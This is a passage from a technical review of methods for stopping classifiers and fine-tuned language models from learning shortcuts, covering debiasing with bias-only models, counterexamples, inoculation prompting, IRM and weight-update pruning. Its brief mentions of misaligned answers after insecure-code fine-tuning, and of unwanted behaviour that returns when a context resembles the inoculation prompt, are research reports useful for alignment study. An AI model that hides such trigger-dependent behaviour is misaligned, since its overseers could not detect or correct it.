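In ordinary training it would be 0.60. Training still increases the classifier's reliance on words in the text that indicate the label, because the bias-only model doesn't use them.

### How much accuracy comes back

Clark and colleagues tested this product and several alternatives on their three synthetic versions of MNLI. Each cell shows accuracy with random cues, then accuracy with cues as in training.

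| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% / 86.5% | 68.1% / 83.6% | 63.2% / 87.9% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% / 82.7% | 70.4% / 83.3% | 69.8% / 85.5% |
| Product | 76.3% / 81.3% | 77.3% / 80.4% | 71.9% / 85.0% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% / 81.4% | 77.8% / 78.9% | 75.8% / 77.7% |
| Random cues in training | 78.9% / 78.9% | 78.9% / 78.9% | 78.9% / 78.9% |

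On the Indicator data, the product recovered 6.9 of the 9.6 points lost to the bias. Normalised reliance, calculated from the same accuracies, fell from 0.37 to 0.11.

Reweighting, a simpler use of the bias-only model, multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the true label. This did little for the Excluder data, where the digit rules out one label and leaves two. The bias-only model gives the true label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so nearly all examples get the same weight.

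#### Where the simple product fails

The product formula assumes that the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the label is fixed, which isn't true of the Dependent data. There, the last token shows whether the front digit is reliable, but the bias-only model receives only the front digit. It therefore assigns that digit's label a probability of about 79% even when the digit is random.

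The main classifier receives the last token as input, so it can lower the joint loss by offsetting the bias-only model's overconfidence. It does this by learning a bias against the digit's label. If the text gave no evidence, cancelling the error completely would require giving the digit's label a probability of only about 6%. The main classifier gave it 22.5% on average, so it cancelled only part of the error. The bias-only model is removed at test time, but the main classifier is still biased against the digit's label.

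Clark and colleagues' repair, the learned-mixin, lets the main classifier decide how much the bias-only model counts for each input:

joint(*y*) is proportional to *m*(*y*) · *b*(*y*)^*g*(*x*),

where *g*(*x*) is a number of at least zero that the main classifier calculates from the input. At *g* = 1 this is the simple product, and at *g* = 0 it ignores the bias-only model. On the Dependent data, the classifier learned a *g* of 0.00 when the last token marked the digit as random and about 1.9 otherwise. With random digits, it then gave the digit's label 34.5% on average when the last token marked the digit as unreliable, close to the unbiased 33.3%.

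This freedom also lets the classifier set *g* to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself, which sometimes happened on other datasets. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty that forces the bias-only model to contribute. On one reading-comprehension task, the penalty raised the average *g* from 0.13 to 5.16 and the score on misleading passages from 42 to 52. But they used the test set to choose the penalty's strength, so someone without such a test set might not do as well.

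#### What it costs

On the Indicator data, accuracy with the training cues fell from 86.5% to 81.3% under the product. Most of this drop is the loss of accuracy that came from the cues, since a network trained on random digits scores only 78.9%. When the digits are random, the product still scores 2.6 points below that network, which is a better measure of the harm.

With natural cues, the cost depends on what the bias-only model sees. He and colleagues tried one that read only the hypothesis and another that used word overlap, negation and length. These are BERT's results on MNLI and on the HANS pairs where the subsequence heuristic is wrong:

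| Training | MNLI accuracy | F1 on non-entailed subsequence pairs (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 0.4 |
| Against the hypothesis-only model | 84.3% | 23.7 |
| Against the overlap model | 81.7% | 41.2 |

The overlap model matches the bias that HANS tests, and it gave the larger gain but had the larger downside. A bias-only model can also capture so much of the sentences' meaning that training does little to make the main classifier learn it. When He and colleagues used a bias-only model that was given all the words of both sentences but not their order, ESIM's accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.0% to 62.3%.

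The main model also learns less from every example that the bias-only model solves, which reduces the effective amount of training data. For BERT on HANS, Clark and colleagues found that reweighting scored 69.2%, better than any of their product methods. The simple product scored 67.9%, and ordinary training scored 62.4%. Results varied widely between runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

### Why a cheating rate of 1.0 needs more information

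At a cheating rate of 1.0, the bias-only model assigns 100% probability to the true label on every example. The joint prediction is then perfect before the main classifier has learned anything, so every gradient is zero. In this test, He and colleagues' debiased models guessed at random, like the ordinary ones. Reweighting also fails, because every example gets a weight of zero.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, studied a similar case with small language models. They put a marker at the start of every negative IMDB review and left the positive reviews unmarked. Fine-tuning on these reviews lowered a half-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from about 87% to about 51% on a test set balanced between cases where the marker was helpful and cases where it was misleading. Shrinking the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights improved accuracy, but only by returning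 the model to its original state.

The sentiment of the reviews also predicted the labels, and the original model could already recognise it, so the marker was not quite the only signal available to fine-tuning, although Sun and Troitskii describe it that way. It is more accurate to say that the marker left the model no need to use sentiment. The original model's 87% also provided information, since it came from pretraining data without the marker.

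### Adding counterexamples

Training examples in which the cue and the label disagree give a classifier the most direct evidence that the cue is unreliable. The 30,000 template pairs that repaired BERT's performance on HANS worked this way, though they also taught the model a new shortcut about passives.

Redwood Research's 2026 feature-strength study tested how many such examples a classifier needs. The researchers added examples of the two feature combinations missing from the training data, such as Spanish prose and English code, and labelled them by the weaker feature. For both fine-tuned classifiers and probes, the number of counterexamples mattered rather than their share of the training set.

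This seems to conflict with the cheating-prefix experiment, in which about 37,000 counterexamples did not stop BERT from relying on the prefix at a cheating rate of 0.9. The description-length theory of Marty and colleagues suggests how both results can be true. In the example used earlier, the text rule replaced the prefix rule after about 24,000 examples at a cheating rate of 0.9 and about 155,000 at 0.99. Those examples would include about 1,600 and 1,000 counterexamples, respectively, so the number of counterexamples is similar even though their share differs tenfold.

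The number of counterexamples may therefore determine whether a classifier learns to use the text. Their share of the training data still matters when the text leaves the label uncertain, because the best weight for the prefix then depends on how often it predicts the label correctly.

#### A third cell of the grid

The same researchers also tried adding the whole of one missing cell. For the language example, the training set would be:

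| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Added, label Y |
| English | Test | Training, label Y |

Spanish now occurs with both labels, so language alone no longer determines the label. Across 663 pairs of features, adding the cell moved nearly every classifier towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats. In 69% of cases, the classifier also classified the fourth cell correctly.

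The method failed systematically when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature. Most failures involved safety-related features such as lying, which are already weak. When the shortcut changed the whole text, as leetspeak does, the third cell hardly helped.

Three cells do not fully determine the rule either, because "Answer X only if the text is both Spanish and code" fits all three but gives the wrong answer for English code. A designer who can produce examples of English code, the fourth cell, should therefore include some.

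#### Random prefixes for reward models

Kumar and colleagues used a similar remedy for reward models that preferred answers beginning with "I am a woman." They made three extra copies of every training example, put randomly chosen prefixes in front of the two answers, and kept the original preference. They assumed the prefixes would not change which answer people preferred. A script can produce these counterexamples without new human judgements.

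After this training, the prefixes changed Llama 2 7B's accuracy much less, and its overall accuracy hardly fell. Training with racial prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though less than training with gender prefixes did. The model therefore seems to have learned something that applies to similar prefixes as well as the ones it was trained on.

It still clearly preferred answers without any prefix. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a better ability to recognise irrelevant text, but a high win rate can also reflect a very weak preference.

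### Naming the intended feature

An instruction can also supply the missing information to a classifier built on a language model. In the feature-strength study, one prompt told the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. The training data were unchanged, so two features still matched the labels equally well.

With such prompts, fine-tuned classifiers moved towards the named feature in the large majority of 1,326 tests, usually even when that feature had been losing. Some very strong features, such as leetspeak, had less influence when the prompt named them, perhaps because their influence was already close to its maximum. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming the feature worked well even when the feature was lying.

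The instruction barely changed the linear probes' results, although it came before the passage and could have affected the passage's activations. The activations at the passage's words hardly changed, so a probe that averages over them had little new to learn from. The instruction seems to affect how the model uses a feature in its answer more than how it represents the passage. This is a reason to prefer fine-tuning to a probe when the intended feature is weak.

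### Naming the shortcut instead

In inoculation prompting, the training prompt describes or asks for the unwanted behaviour, and the test prompt leaves that out. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on a spurious correlation in restaurant reviews.

Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned to score reviews from 0 to 4. Each review was followed by a list of the topics it mentioned, such as food or service. In the training data, every review tagged "ambiance" had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed the correlation. The tag only narrowed the score to a range, so the model still had to use the text to choose a score within that range.

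One inoculation prompt stated that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. With the best such prompt, the model recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, averaged over at least ten runs. Prompts that named food or shoe size instead did much worse, so changing the prompt between training and testing did not by itself produce the benefit. Adding an instruction only at test time that scores range from 0 to 4 regardless of category made little difference.

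No training review contradicted the link between the tag and the range. The extra information came from the prompt and from what the model had already learned about sentiment.

#### Why asking for a shortcut can prevent it

Wichers and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model:

change in the behaviour = *k* × (level that training rewards − level that the prompt already produces).

The left side is measured without the prompt, and *k* is how much of a change learned with the prompt remains when the prompt is removed. Suppose *k* is 1, the untrained model's reliance on the tag is 10 out of 100, and the training data reward a reliance of 90. Ordinary training then raises reliance by 80 points. If the inoculation prompt raises reliance to 80 before training, training adds only 10 points.

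The prompt thus works much like a bias-only model. It already accounts for the shortcut, so there is less pressure during training to encode it in the weights. This explanation also predicts which prompts will work. In the restaurant experiment, prompts that made the untrained model rely more on the tag worked better as inoculations, with a correlation of 0.90.

A prompt can also hinder learning of the intended feature if it elicits that feature too. In one smaller test, the training answers were both playful and empathetic, and empathy was the intended feature. A prompt that asked for playfulness prevented the model from learning both playfulness and empathy, presumably because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

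#### The shortcut may remain behind the prompt

When Wichers and colleagues put the statement about ambiance back into the test prompt, the inoculated model was less accurate than a model trained without the statement. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that inoculated models may learn to show a trait only when something in the context triggers it. They also found that a trait occasionally appeared without the inoculation prompt.

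*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) notes that unwanted behaviour can return under prompts that only resemble the inoculation prompt. It found the same problem with its own method, which uses an invented "quarantine" token. Those experiments concern misaligned answers from chat models, but a classifier could have the same weakness, so it makes sense to test an inoculated classifier with several prompts that mention the shortcut as well as with the ordinary prompt.

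### What each method requires

Inoculation requires someone to know the shortcut well enough to describe it. Other methods require less knowledge of the shortcut, but they all need some further assumption to work from biased data.

| Method | What the user has to know or have |
|---|---|
| Deleting or randomising the prefix | The prefix |
| Product or learned-mixin with a bias-only model | Roughly which part of the input contains the cue |
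| Product with a small, weak model | That the cue is easier to learn than the task |
| Counterexamples or a third cell | The cue, and examples in which it conflicts with the label |
| Naming the intended feature | A description of the task |
| Inoculation prompt | A description of the cue |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Two or more datasets in which the cue differs in strength |
| Truncating the fine-tuning update | A way to measure reliance on the cue |
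| GRASP | That the cue is strong and much the same in every example |

He and colleagues' prefix experiment shows that rough knowledge of the bias can be enough. Their bias-only model read the whole hypothesis, since they assumed that a developer would suspect the hypothesis without knowing about the prefix. A small model can serve as the bias-only model without any such knowledge, because its limited size makes it learn mostly easy cues. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, compared the two approaches for BERT on MNLI. The best accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs was 67% with a bias-only model built from overlap features and 75% with a tiny BERT that had no information about the bias, compared with 39% after ordinary training. If an intended feature is also easy to learn, the small model would learn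 it too, which would be a problem for this second approach.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead looks for cues whose strength varies. It minimises

Σ over training sets of [loss + *λ* · (slope of the loss)²],

where the slope shows how the loss would change if all the classifier's scores grew slightly, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two labels and the prefix is right 70% of the time in one dataset and 90% in the other. The best weight for the prefix is then 0.8 nats in the first and 2.2 in the second. A classifier that relies on the prefix will be overconfident in one dataset or underconfident in the other, and will pay a penalty. If the prefix is equally reliable in both, IRM has no reason to reject it.

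When Grunenwald and colleagues reversed the cues they had inserted or selected, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine experiments, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training set, IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training. They trained only a single layer, so full fine-tuning may give different results.

#### Looking for the shortcut in the weights

Two methods from 2026 search the fine-tuning update, which is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. Both use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by strength.

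Sun and Troitskii kept the strongest 5% to 20% of the directions and discarded the rest. On four datasets with natural shortcuts, this reduced the accuracy gap between cases where the shortcut helps and cases where it misleads by 23% to 68%, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The method needs no retraining, but they chose how many directions to keep by measuring that gap, which requires knowing the shortcut.

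Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, take almost the opposite approach. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes a model with LoRA, finds the strongest direction in each update, and repeats the fine-tuning while blocking changes in that direction. They prove that this finds the unwanted feature if the feature pushes every example the same way and is improbable under the pretrained model, and if the task itself is varied. In a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, GRASP removed the misaligned answers to unrelated questions and kept 98% of the task performance.

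One method thus treats the strongest direction as the shortcut, while the other keeps it as the task. Both approaches could suit their own cases, since a malicious tone shared by every training example may dominate an update, while a cue that helps with only some examples may not. But someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is has little basis for choosing between them. GRASP's simplest form is also a poor fit for prefixes that name different labels, because they push the model towards different answers. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test it on classifiers.

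### Does balancing the data remove the bias?

One way to try to remove dataset bias at its source is to reweight the data until no word predicts the label. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried this in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. For SNLI, they weighted the training pairs to spread each of 3,866 words as evenly as possible over the labels, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the weighted data.

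The test for bias compared accuracy on examples where a word had its usual label with accuracy on examples where it had a different one. Before reweighting, the probability of seeing such a large difference by chance was at most about 10⁻²³. After reweighting, it was still only about 10⁻¹⁴. Networks without pretraining also remained biased, so pretraining can't be the only cause.

One explanation is that a classifier could recover the old correlations from pairs of neighbouring words. In SNLI, the average imbalance of single words fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but that of word pairs rose from 0.059 to 0.122.

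The result is less decisive than those tiny probabilities suggest. They measure how certain a difference is, not how large. Reweighting removed only about 30% of the imbalance in SNLI, so the model was likely to keep some bias. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder for other reasons, as Serrano and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence from Quora question pairs is stronger, because the imbalance fell by about 70% and the bias was still clearly detectable. On a third dataset, QNLI, the fine-tuned models showed no significant bias after reweighting.

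An inserted prefix avoids the problem with word pairs. A script assigns it independently of the wording, so reweighting can balance the prefix without unbalancing particular words, except by chance. But at a cheating rate of 0.9, each counterexample would need 28 times the weight of a matching example. The classifier would have to learn a lot from a few texts and might memorise them instead.

### Does a debiased classifier still contain the cue?

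Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes to detect a cue in a classifier's activations, such as whether every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. They measured compression, the number of bits needed to send the answers without the activations divided by the number needed with them. Higher compression means the cue is easier to extract.

For lexical overlap on MNLI, compression (higher means the cue is easier to extract) was 1.9 in pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 3.6 to 4.9 after different debiasing methods. The debiased models relied less on overlap in their answers but represented it more clearly. In six of seven combinations of dataset and cue, all but negation on MNLI, models that improved more on shifted tests tended to have more extractable bias. Each correlation came from only six to eight models.

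Mendelson and Belinkov note that this isn't necessarily bad. A classifier may need to recognise word overlap to handle it correctly. In the Dependent data, for example, a network that has learned to give the digit's label less probability must first detect the digit. Finding the prefix in a classifier's activations with a probe is therefore poor evidence that the classifier follows it, and changing the prefix on the same text remains the better test.
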